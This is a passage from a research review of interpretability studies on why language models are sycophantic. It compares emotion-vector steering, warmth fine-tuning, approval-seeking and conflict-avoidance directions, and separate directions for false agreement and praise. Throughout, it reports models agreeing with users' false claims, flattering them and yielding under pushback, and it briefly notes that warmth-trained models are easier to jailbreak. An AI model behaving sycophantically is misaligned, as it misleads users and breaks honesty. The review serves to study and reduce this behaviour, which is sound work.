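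High strengths can also break the model's output. In tests of whether the model refuses requests, fewer than 2% of outputs were broken at strengths up to 0.20, but at 0.45 the figure was 29–71% for arousal and 84–94% for negative valence. Sun and colleagues don't give matching rates for the sycophancy tests, whose main results come from a strength of 0.30. At 0.20, where the text was probably still sound, reducing valence lowered agreement on the political questions from 78% to 62%, while reducing arousal lowered it only to 74%.

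Sun and colleagues also proposed a mechanism they call lexical mediation. Words typical of refusal, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie in a different part of the valence-arousal plane from words such as "Here" and "Yes". Steering along the plane therefore makes some opening words more likely and others less likely, and the rest of the answer follows from them. To test this, they froze the scores of 21 such tokens at their initial values. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing 21 random tokens had no effect.

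If the same mechanism drives sycophancy, steering could change agreement without involving any representation of the user or their approval. But the evidence so far covers only refusal, and it isn't clear how the mechanism would apply to multiple-choice questions.

### Why the two studies disagree

The findings conflict most clearly on "calm". Calm is at the low end of the arousal scale by definition, so the Llama results suggest that adding it should reduce sycophancy, but in Claude it increased sycophancy. The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

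| | Sofroniew and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the sycophancy test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Source texts | Stories by Claude, 171 emotions | Labelled texts, 27 emotions |
| Activations | Average from the 50th token | Last token |
| Steering | One emotion at a time | Valence or arousal separately |
| Sycophancy test | Written replies to implausible claims | Multiple-choice opinion questions |
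| Broken output | No rate in the main text | Under 2% at 0.20, 29–94% at 0.45 (refusal tests) |

The most important difference is probably in how sycophancy was tested. A vector that makes the model warmer can easily raise the score of a written reply through its tone, but tone can't affect the score when the model only picks an option. The questions also differ, since agreeing with someone's politics isn't a factual error like agreeing that a painting predicted the future.

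*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) provides direct evidence that multiple-choice tests of sycophancy and tests of written replies can give different results. It used 300 multiple-choice sycophancy questions from the same research group as the questions Sun and colleagues used. Strong steering towards sycophancy made a model answer "Agree" more often in general, even on the 100 questions where the sycophantic answer was to disagree. This lowered its sycophancy score, although its written replies had become strongly sycophantic. A change in matching answers may therefore partly reflect a preference for certain options.

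The vectors also differ in what they isolate. The "loving" vector contains positive valence, some level of arousal, and whatever is specific to love, and any of these could affect sycophancy. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't steer with valence or arousal alone in this test, so their results are consistent with valence explaining the effect but don't establish that it does. Model size and training could also matter. Sun and colleagues repeated their steering in Qwen3‑8B and Qwen3‑14B, but only for refusal, and needed about seven times the strength for comparable effects. To settle this, researchers would have to steer one model with both kinds of vector and score it on both kinds of test.

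### What carries over to open models

Other researchers have rebuilt the emotion vectors in open models and found a similar valence pattern. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated another 205,200 stories with Claude and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The main direction of variation again correlated with valence (0.72). Since this was a base model, the structure doesn't depend on preference training.

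Some of the correlation comes from vocabulary. Hollowell repeated the analysis on the token embeddings, which represent each token before the model has combined information from different words. The correlation with valence was already 0.48, even though the stories never named their emotions. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18, compared with 0.67 at the layer used for the main analysis.

Arousal is harder to identify consistently because its rank among the directions depends on which emotions the researcher chooses. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions, the number in Sun and colleagues' study, the second direction no longer matched arousal in about two-thirds of cases. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that all six models tested still represented arousal when the analysis used 45 emotions, but it moved from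 the second direction to the third.

The choice of stories also affects the results. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each. Correlations with valence peaked at 0.72 or higher in every combination of model and stories. Correlations with arousal peaked at 0.41–0.45 with Gemma's stories, but only 0.17–0.21 with Apertus's. In Gemma, valence was clearest at layer 16 of 42 and then faded, while in Apertus it emerged only in the second half of the network. A layer that works well for steering one model could therefore be a poor choice in another.

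Neither of these replications included steering, but Hong steered Llama 3.1 8B and found the sharpest divergence from Claude. Hong and the Claude study both asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In Claude, emotions whose vectors were more active on preferred activities also tended to make activities more attractive when the researchers added those vectors, with a correlation of 0.85. In Llama, the correlation was −0.96, and emotions associated with preferred activities made the steered activities less attractive on average.

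Hong attributes the reversal to unpleasant and unsafe activities, whose ratings fell so much under positive steering in Llama that they outweighed gains elsewhere. The effects were also tiny. Adding "content" lowered Llama's ratings by 4.6 points on average, whereas adding "blissful" had raised Claude's by 212. Hong steered at one layer and Anthropic at several, which may explain part of the gap. An earlier version of Hong's experiment, with fewer emotions and activities, found a positive correlation, so the reversal may depend on the list of activities as much as on the model.

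Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, compared nine models from five families. Depending on the architecture, steering with emotion vectors produced coherent changes, endless repetition or garbled text. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that two models with largely the same arrangement of emotions differed in compliance, and attributes the difference to later processing. Finding Claude's emotion vectors in an open model therefore does not guarantee that they affect agreement in the same way. Neither Hollowell, van der Ben and colleagues nor Hong tested sycophancy.

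### Training models to be warmer

Researchers can also test the link between warmth and agreement by fine-tuning models instead of editing their activations. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT‑4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then used the rewritten replies to fine-tune GPT‑4o and four open models with 8 to about 70 billion parameters.

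The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical knowledge.

The sycophancy test added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," to see whether the model would adopt the user's wrong answer. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' on these questions, compared with 6.8 points higher on questions with no stated belief or emotion. Most of the gap was present even when the user offered no opinion, so warmth training made the models less accurate in general as well as more sycophantic.

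The gap in errors between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) found a similar effect of distress in commercial models that had no special training. Across six of them, the average score for endorsing a user's premature decision rose from 27.9 to 41.8 when the user sounded distressed, although Claude Opus showed no significant change.

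Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Prompting for warmth without training had weaker and less consistent effects. These checks make warmth the likely cause, though the warm and cold replies may also have differed in other ways.

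Warmth training may affect safety as well as accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as before. But Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warm models were easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers). They suspect the training data may be the cause, and propose pairing warm replies with disagreeable users to give the model examples of staying kind under pressure.

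Like the steering experiments in Claude, these results show that pushing a model towards warmth can make it agree more with false claims. They don't show that the same vectors are responsible. People are often less honest in order to be kind, so a model could learn warmth and false agreement together without any change in how it represents emotion. To test whether the vectors are involved, researchers could compute the "loving" vector in one of the open models, measure whether warmth training makes it more active, and ablate it to see whether the extra errors disappear.

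## Whether an approval-seeking direction drives agreement

It is not obvious why positive emotions such as happiness or love would make a model more likely to accept false claims. The approval-seeking hypothesis is that a vector for positive emotion may also partly represent a wish to please, which may raise sycophancy. This could happen because people who want to be liked tend to be both pleasant and agreeable.

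*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) bases its definition of sycophancy on ingratiation theory, which the psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s. In this theory, people win someone's approval by praising them and conforming to their opinions, and often have to hide that they have adjusted their views. The paper defines sycophancy as the gap between an agent's independent position and the one it expresses to a person whose approval it seeks. Deference to an expert could produce the same gap, so to test whether approval-seeking causes it, researchers need a representation of approval-seeking that they can change separately from positive emotion.

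### Separating approval-seeking from positive emotion

*The Geometry of Yes*, which Pushpita Das published on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, is the most direct test of the hypothesis so far. Das used two open models, Qwen 2.5‑32B‑Instruct and Gemma 3 27B IT, and built vectors from stories much as Sofroniew and colleagues had for Claude. The dataset had 600 stories for each of 21 emotions and related states, covering 50 topics, and 600 neutral stories on the same topics.

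Das then averaged related vectors into groups. The positive group combined "happy", "loving" and "proud", the approval group combined approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing, and a distress group combined "ashamed", "socially anxious" and "conflict-avoidant". Das calls the approval group the compliance group, but it represents a motive, not the act of going along with someone.

The approval group lay close to positive emotion, with a similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma, while the distress group lay on the negative side. "Submissive" and "deferential" fell between the two and aligned only weakly with either. These models therefore have no single direction for all the states that might lead a person to give in. Das included neither word in the steered groups, so the results provide little evidence about deference.

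The study measured sycophancy, which Das defined as validating or agreeing with a user's false or questionable claim. Das used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 100 prompts, 20 in each of five categories: delusional claims, bad business ideas, beliefs that the world is unreal, incorrect code and pseudoscience. Das then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify each reply as sycophantic, appropriate or a refusal, and separately to rate its tone as warm, neutral or harsh. Das steered at layer 40, a little under two-thirds of the way through each model. The steering strength went up to 0.5 times the typical activation length in Qwen, but only 0.2 times in Gemma, to keep Gemma's output stable.

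Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Adding the positive group's vector made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Adding the approval group's vector raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma, as the hypothesis predicts.

Das then used orthogonal projection to remove the positive group's direction from the approval vector, and scaled what was left (the residual) to the same length as the other steering vectors. The approval residual no longer raised sycophancy. In Qwen the rate ended at about 18%, and Das reports a decrease in Gemma too. However, the positive vector still raised sycophancy in both models after Das removed the approval direction from it.

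The pattern was similar in longer conversations with Qwen, in which a frustrated user repeated the claim without new evidence and accused the model of being closed-minded. The rate without steering was higher than in the single-reply test.

Das concludes that approval-seeking does not drive sycophancy in this decomposition. Positive valence in general doesn't seem to either, since replies stayed warm when Das steered with the approval residual. Das suggests that steering with such a direction might reduce sycophancy without making a model harsh.

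### The size of the reversal

The rise from 20% to 80% and the fall to 18% after the projection are both far too large to be noise. With 100 prompts and a rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points.

The fall from 20% to 18% amounts to only two prompts. Even if two replies changed from sycophantic to appropriate and none changed the other way, that would be no more surprising than two coin tosses landing on the same side. Das says sycophancy falls as the steering strength increases, and a steady trend over many strengths would be better evidence than the last point alone. But for Qwen, the safe reading is that the approval residual had little or no effect. A two-point change is also too small to support using the residual to remedy sycophancy.

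Steering with any vector, even a random one, can also cause small decreases in agreement. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B with ten random vectors and asked it philosophy questions on which the user had stated an opinion. On average, adding the vectors lowered the rate of agreement by 1.6 points and subtracting them lowered it by 5.3 points. The study used a newer Qwen model and a multiple-choice test, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they show why a two-point fall needs a comparison with random vectors, which Das does not report.

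Das also does not test the vectors on true claims. Buchan (2026) warns that a direction computed from agreeing and disagreeing answers will partly encode agreement in general, so steering against it might also suppress agreement with correct statements. Das's vectors come from stories instead, but their effects may also reflect agreement in general. The prompts all test how a model responds to doubtful claims, so a general increase or decrease in agreement would look like a change in sycophancy.

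### What the projection can show

A simple calculation, which Das does not make, shows why the approval residual's effect is hard to interpret. Let p be the positive vector and a the approval vector, each scaled to length 1. Assume that the reported similarity of 0.74 is the cosine between them at the steered layer. The approval residual is then

r = (a − 0.74p) / 0.67,

where dividing by 0.67, which is √(1 − 0.74²), restores the length to 1.

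Now suppose that effects on sycophancy add linearly, so that the effect of a sum of vectors is the sum of their effects. If p has an effect of 1 and a has an effect of 0.6, the effect of r is

(0.6 − 0.74) / 0.67 ≈ −0.21.

In this example, steering with the approval-seeking vector alone raises sycophancy, but steering with its residual lowers it. The sign of the residual's effect depends on whether the approval vector has more or less than 74% of the positive vector's effect. The table applies the same formula to other values and to the reverse operation.

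| Effect of approval vector (positive vector = 1) | Approval vector, positive removed | Positive vector, approval removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.21 | +0.83 |
| 0.74 | 0 | +0.67 |
| 1.00 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| 1.50 | +1.13 | −0.16 |

Both original vectors raise sycophancy in every row. In the last row, the positive-emotion residual is the one that lowers sycophancy, but this does not mean that positive emotion has no effect. Das's results match the first two rows. They compare the effects of two overlapping vectors and do not show that approval-seeking has no effect.

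The results count against a strong form of the hypothesis, in which positive emotion raises sycophancy only because its vector overlaps with approval-seeking. If that were true, the positive vector p would have 0.74 times the effect of the approval vector a, so a would have an effect of about 1.35 on the table's scale. Removing approval-seeking from the positive vector would leave no effect, while the approval residual would have a large one. Das found the reverse, so something in the positive vector that is not in the approval vector raises sycophancy.

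It isn't clear what the overlap represents. A cosine of 0.74 means that 55% of the approval vector's squared length lies along the positive vector. Projection treats all of this as positive emotion, but the happy, loving and proud characters in the stories may also want to please people. Both groups of stories may also contain a third element, such as friendly agreement, that affects sycophancy more than the desire for approval or positive emotion does.

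Part of the positive group's effect in Qwen and Gemma could also come from arousal. Sun and colleagues found that higher arousal increased agreement in their tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that steering strongly towards positive valence raised the arousal of the generated text by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.50 for steering directly towards high arousal. Das did not steer with arousal separately, and treats the second main direction among the emotion vectors as only a plausible match for it.

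The assumption of linear effects is also doubtful. A rate cannot rise above 100%, so equal increases in steering strength must have smaller effects near that limit. Das's approval residual is also rescaled, so at a given strength it contains about one and a half times as much of the approval-specific part as the full approval vector does. Kelkar and colleagues caution against inferring a component's effect from its length in this way, since a small component can have a large influence on later layers. They recommend steering with each part at matched strengths. For Das's vectors, that would mean adding 0.74p and 0.67r separately, then checking whether their effects sum to the effect of a.

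### Stories about people who seek approval

Even if the vectors separate cleanly, the approval vector might not represent anything about the model's own behaviour. It comes from stories in which a character seeks approval, so it represents the model's concept of such a character. Finding a vector for a state does not show that the model is in that state. Sofroniew and colleagues note that their method could produce vectors for many other concepts, including hunger and physical soreness, which do not readily apply to a language model.

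Stories may also present people-pleasing as a weakness or describe the anxiety behind it. If removing the positive direction leaves mostly those elements, steering with the remainder might make the model more sensitive to a user who is seeking praise. It might also make the model represent the user as the approval-seeker, because story-based emotion vectors can apply to any character. Both possibilities are untested, but either could explain why the approval residual did not raise sycophancy in a model that does seek approval.

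Vectors taken from a model's own replies avoid part of this problem. Kelkar and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had computed by subtracting a model's activations as the default assistant from its activations while playing a role. They expected steering towards three conformist roles (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator) to raise sycophancy. Gemma 2 27B agreed with users 59.7% of the time before steering, and steering towards these roles changed that rate by only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. The test revealed little about Qwen 3 32B because the model already agreed 84% of the time before steering, and strong steering towards Pacifist made it repeat itself.

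This result fits poorly with the idea that pushing a model towards any accommodating character makes it sycophantic. But a peacekeeper wants to reduce conflict and may not care about being liked, so the result is only indirect evidence about approval-seeking. Vennemeyer and colleagues started from the behaviour itself, contrasting sycophantic agreement and praise with genuine agreement.

### Conflict avoidance as an alternative

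A model might agree to avoid a dispute rather than to win approval. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared these explanations in Gemma‑2‑9B‑it. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking an employee to sign off a misleading report. For each one, the model played an approval-seeking person, a conflict-avoidant person, a person who values warmth and harmony, and a neutral person. A judge scored how far each reply accommodated the other people, on measures such as agreement, flattery and giving in to pressure.

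The three accommodating personas produced similar replies but distinct activations. At layer 18, the neutral persona's activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoidant persona in 84.7% of cases, and to those of the approval-seeking persona in only 6.8%. Jain and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may leave models in a conflict-avoidant state by default.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The neutral persona was also a role, instructed to respond honestly and keep its own view when it believed it was right, so its activations may not resemble the ordinary assistant's. The researchers also didn't compare the results with a base model, which they would need to do to attribute the pattern to training. The conflict-avoidant persona's activations differed only slightly from the neutral ones, so it would be the nearest of the three whatever the model's default state, though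 a clustering method still separated all four personas perfectly. When the researchers compared the wording of the replies instead of the activations, the neutral persona was closest to the approval-seeking one in 54.2% of cases.

Jain and colleagues and Das also found different relationships between approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. In Jain and colleagues' study of Gemma‑2‑9B‑it, the average shifts from the neutral persona to the approval-seeking and conflict-avoidant personas had a cosine of 0.63. In Das's models, the two motives lay on opposite sides of the valence axis. The source material probably explains much of this difference. Jain and colleagues told both personas to adjust their position under pressure, so the shifts share a tendency to agree, whereas Das's stories differ in mood. A label such as "approval-seeking" can therefore refer to quite different directions in different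 studies.

### Steered and ordinary sycophancy

Das acknowledges that adding a direction can change replies even if ordinary sycophancy doesn't depend on it. The study is also limited by its use of synthetic stories, and it treats each emotion as a straight line in activation space, though the true representation may be curved or spread over several directions. Das's leading explanation for the effect of positive emotion is that preference training and instruction tuning link a pleasant tone to deference when a user disagrees, but the steering experiments do not test this.

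Das did not run the use test. If ablating the approval vector in an unsteered model reduced its 17–20% rate of sycophantic replies, that would support the approval-seeking hypothesis despite the result with the residual.

Jain and colleagues came closer to such a test, though they worked with personas instead of the ordinary assistant. Adding eight approval-seeking directions to the neutral persona's activations reproduced about 98% of the change that the approval-seeking persona caused. Removing 32 such directions from the approval-seeking persona's own activations at layer 22 had little effect on its next word. After subtracting the effect of removing random directions, the change was 0.8% of the effect of zeroing the layer's whole output, or 6.8% for directions found by a different method.

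Zeroing a layer is so destructive that almost any targeted change will look small by comparison. The researchers also removed the directions only at the last token of a single layer. The persona's instructions remained in the prompt, so later layers could have restored the missing information from them. This null result therefore does not rule out that the model uses a representation of approval-seeking.

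## Separate directions for agreement and for praise

If sycophancy comes from a wish to please, the same internal cause might produce both flattery and agreement with false claims. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models have separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. They could use each direction to change its behaviour while barely affecting the other two. This is the most direct evidence that models don't represent sycophancy as a single thing, though it is less clear what the directions do represent.

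### Four kinds of reply

The researchers classified each reply by comparing the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the correct answer y*. Compliance here means repeating the user's claim.

| | Answer is correct (y = y*) | Answer is false (y ≠ y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user (y = c) | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees (y ≠ c) | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

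If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, answering 5 is sycophantic agreement and answering 6 is correct disagreement.

A model that doesn't know the answer might reasonably trust the user, so the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer when nobody had stated an opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one and appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled answers.

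One of the nine datasets had 8,000 arithmetic examples, and the other eight had about 4,000 each, on subjects such as which country a city is in and what a Spanish word means. Two of the eight were negated versions, as in "The city of X is not in Y", so a direction that works across all nine can't rely only on which words usually occur together.

To study praise, the researchers inserted phrases such as "That was such an insightful question" into replies. They introduced the user as a professor of the subject, so calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 was plainly excessive. The researchers counted all such praise as sycophantic because there is no objective standard for when praise is deserved.

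The unsteered models almost never agreed with the false claims that passed the knowledge filter, so they can't have written most of the sycophantic replies used to compute the vectors. The vectors therefore show how a model represents a sycophantic reply in its input, which may differ from what leads it to write one. The researchers took the activations from the end of each reply. In Llama‑3.3‑70B, vectors from that position had an AUROC of 0.97 on arithmetic and 1.00 on general claims, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for vectors from two tokens earlier.

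### How the directions separate with depth

For each behaviour and layer, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector on each of nine datasets and then found the main direction the vectors shared. In layers 2–10 of Qwen3‑30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose moderately again from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer.

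Classification errors followed the same pattern. In the early layers of Llama‑3.3‑70B, the vectors misclassified 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine, but almost never misclassified agreement as disagreement. In the late layers, they misclassified only 7% of sycophantic agreements as genuine. The geometry was similar in GPT‑OSS‑20B, Llama‑3.1‑8B and Qwen3‑4B. None of these were base models, so the results can't show whether preference training creates the separation.

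A low cosine is weak evidence of separation on its own. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes for different kinds of truth and measured how well each worked on the others' data. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in that performance. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more explained 98%:

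cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the first number has 100 times the variance of the second and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The two directions would then rank most texts similarly despite pointing in nearly opposite directions.

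### Steering one behaviour at a time

Steering is a stronger test, and Vennemeyer and colleagues carried it out in three models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. At each layer, they calculated the selectivity ratio introduced earlier, now with a floor of one point:

s = change in the target behaviour / max(1 point, largest change in another behaviour),

with changes in percentage points. The floor stops the ratio from becoming enormous when the other behaviours hardly move. The table gives the average changes across layers. A layer counts as selective if the target changes by at least 3 points and s is at least 3.

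| Model | Direction | Change in target (points) | Largest other change (points) | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3‑30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3‑4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama‑3.1‑8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
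| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

In Qwen3‑30B, the effects first appeared around layer 20, where the two agreement directions had begun to separate. Steering remained selective after the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours from each vector.

The two kinds of agreement may look more independent than they are because of the model's starting rates. Before steering, the model agreed with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers then steered to increase sycophantic agreement and to reduce genuine agreement. A vector that increased all agreement would raise only the sycophantic kind, since genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and a vector that reduced all agreement would lower only the genuine kind, since sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

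A harder test avoids most of this problem. It used 2,451 prompts about common misconceptions, such as the idea that a secret military base lies under Denver's airport, and did not apply the knowledge filter. Qwen3‑30B began with 49.8% sycophantic agreement and 6.2% genuine agreement. Adding the sycophantic vector raised these to 52.7% and 6.3%, while adding the genuine vector raised them to 50.7% and 9.1%. Each vector mainly increased its own kind of agreement, which two copies of a general agreement vector would not do. But the changes were small, even though the steering coefficient was eight times the one in the main experiment.

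The researchers also computed new vectors from labelled replies in SYCON-Bench, a set of conversations in which the user presses a false assumption over several turns. The sycophantic vector made Qwen3‑30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine vector. But the two vectors added similar numbers of position reversals per conversation, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. The separation is therefore less clear in longer conversations.

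### Sycophantic agreement or falsehood

Sycophantic agreement always involves a false answer, so its direction might only track falsehood. The grid controls for this by including incorrect disagreement, which is also false. If the four kinds of reply were equally common, a pure falsehood score would rank sycophantic agreement above both correct kinds but tie it with incorrect disagreement, giving an AUROC of (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83. The vectors in the middle layers of Qwen3‑30B scored above 0.97. A vector that only made answers false should also have made the model contradict users who were right, but genuine agreement hardly changed.

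These controls don't rule out a combination of agreement and falsehood. A simple calculation, which Vennemeyer and colleagues do not make, shows why. Suppose a model represents whether a reply agrees with the user along a vector g, and whether it is false along a vector f at right angles to g. Leaving out what all replies share, the average activations are g + f for sycophantic agreement, g for genuine agreement, f for incorrect disagreement and 0 for correct disagreement. If the four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives

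sycophantic agreement: (g + f) − (g + 0 + f)/3 = ⅔(g + f)

genuine agreement: g − (g + f + f + 0)/3 = ⅔(g − f).

The cosine between these vectors is (G² − F²)/(G² + F²), where G and F are the lengths of g and f. F is about 7% of G when the cosine is 0.99 and about 93% when it is 0.07. The vectors would therefore separate with depth if the model first represented agreement and then, in later layers, represented falsehood about as strongly.

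The same two vectors could also explain the selective steering.

| Steering | User's claim | Agreement part | Falsehood part | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add sycophantic vector | False | Towards the claim | Towards the claim | Sycophantic agreement rises |
| Add sycophantic vector | True | Towards the claim | Away from the claim | Little change |
| Subtract genuine vector | True | Away from the claim | Away from the claim | Genuine agreement falls |
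| Subtract genuine vector | False | Away from the claim | Towards the claim | Little change |

A language model could therefore produce these experimental results without representing sycophancy as such. A more direct test would add the average activations for sycophantic agreement and correct disagreement, then subtract those for the other two kinds of reply. In the simple model, the result is (g + f) + 0 − g − f = 0. A consistently nonzero result would show that the language model represents agreement with a false claim as more than agreement plus falsehood.

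The choice of comparison examples affects what a probe learns to detect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused part of the data to train probes on Llama‑3.1‑8B. In one pair, a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either repeats this or names Kyrgyzstan. They read activations only from the reply, because a probe on the user's claim could succeed by detecting that the claim was false. Genuine agreements made up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting agreement alone. But every sycophantic reply was false and every other reply was true, so a probe could succeed by detecting falsehood.

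*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives further evidence that falsehood and sycophancy overlap inside models. Pandey studied attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step, in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Between 40% and 87% of the heads most involved in sycophancy were also among those most involved in distinguishing false statements from true ones. Within individual heads, the directions for the two tasks had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81.

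This overlap comes partly from how the comparison is set up. Pandey's sycophancy direction contrasts prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, using activations from before the model replies. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma‑2‑2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed (69% to 70%). These heads therefore seem to help the model resist false claims rather than cause it to agree with them.

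Ying and colleagues found less overlap when they studied answers that a model had changed to match the user. They recorded Llama‑3.3‑70B's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked the questions again with a biography of an expert user who preferred another option. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements barely detected the changed answers (AUROC about 0.55), while probes trained on sycophantic answers detected them almost perfectly. In a related comparison, probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 after later training. Ordinary falsehood therefore doesn't account for all sycophantic answers, although it may be harder to detect in a multiple-choice option than in a complete false sentence.

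### Praise or praising words

The praise direction could also reflect the wording of the inserted phrases. To guard against this, Vennemeyer and colleagues varied the adjectives and sentence structures, and included neutral or negated remarks such as "That's a passable question" and "You are not exceptional". They labelled "terribly effective" as praise and "perfectly adequate" as neutral, so words like "terribly" and "perfectly" did not reliably indicate the label. The direction is therefore unlikely to depend on a few words, or on the presence of a comment about the user.

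The controls do not separate praise from general positivity, because the praising remarks were also more positive than the neutral ones. To separate them, the researchers would need equally positive remarks about someone or something else. The steering results don't separate them either, because the researchers measured praise by having the model complete "you are …" with an adjective and classifying the adjective's sentiment. A vector for general positivity could make that adjective more favourable without making the model more inclined to flatter people.

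The low cosine between the praise and agreement directions shows only that models can represent these two properties of a reply separately. The researchers varied praise and agreement independently, so a difference-in-means vector for praise should average out most differences in agreement. Separate directions also make it possible to suppress flattery without reducing agreement with errors. SAE features labelled as praise are a finer way to isolate it, but they too may track wording rather than a tendency to flatter.

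### False claims and opinions

Sycophantic agreement may have more than one form. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions, where there is no correct answer. They generated 3,000 conversations of each kind. In each one, the user made a claim, the assistant corrected it or took a more neutral view, and the user objected with a phrase such as "No, that's not right." The assistant complied if it then abandoned its earlier position and sided with the user.

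Gemma‑3‑12B and Llama‑3.1‑8B each wrote the next reply, and GPT‑5 labelled it. A human agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample. The researchers selected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples of each kind per model, balancing their average length. They trained a probe on one kind and tested it on both. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | Tested on | Factual probe | Opinion probe | Word-count baseline |
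|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma‑3‑12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama‑3.1‑8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| | Opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma but poorly in Llama. The difference-in-means vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy had a cosine of +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, each vector changed the other kind of sycophancy about as much as its own. In Llama, opinion sycophancy varied by 59 points with its own vector and 19 with the factual one, while factual sycophancy varied by 22 and 11 points.

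The probe results are harder to interpret because the word-count baseline came within 0.03 of the in-domain probes in Gemma and within 0.08 in Llama. In the sample replies, Gemma often used similar phrases whether it was giving in on a factual claim or an opinion, such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and "You're right to push back." The probes may therefore transfer well because they detect this shared wording. A better control would train the word-count classifier on factual examples and test whether it transfers to opinions as well as the probes do.

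The separation in Llama fits the idea that factual sycophancy includes a representation of falsehood that opinion agreement lacks. Pandey similarly found cosines below 0.14 between the directions for opinion agreement and factual sycophancy in the models tested. Gemma‑3‑12B fits this account less well, so the degree of separation may depend on the model.

Baez and colleagues then tested whether the distinction helps to reduce sycophancy in Llama. As a check on quality, they allowed at most 10% of replies to be unclassifiable. A single vector computed from both kinds of example lowered factual sycophancy to 11% at best and opinion sycophancy to 14%. Two vectors with separate strengths lowered them to 9% and 7%. Two vectors should do somewhat better, because their strengths can be adjusted separately and the single vector is roughly their average. The gain is large enough to be useful for opinions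 but is only two points for facts. Vectors for giving in under pushback can also come from other kinds of contrast.

### Different motives for the same agreement

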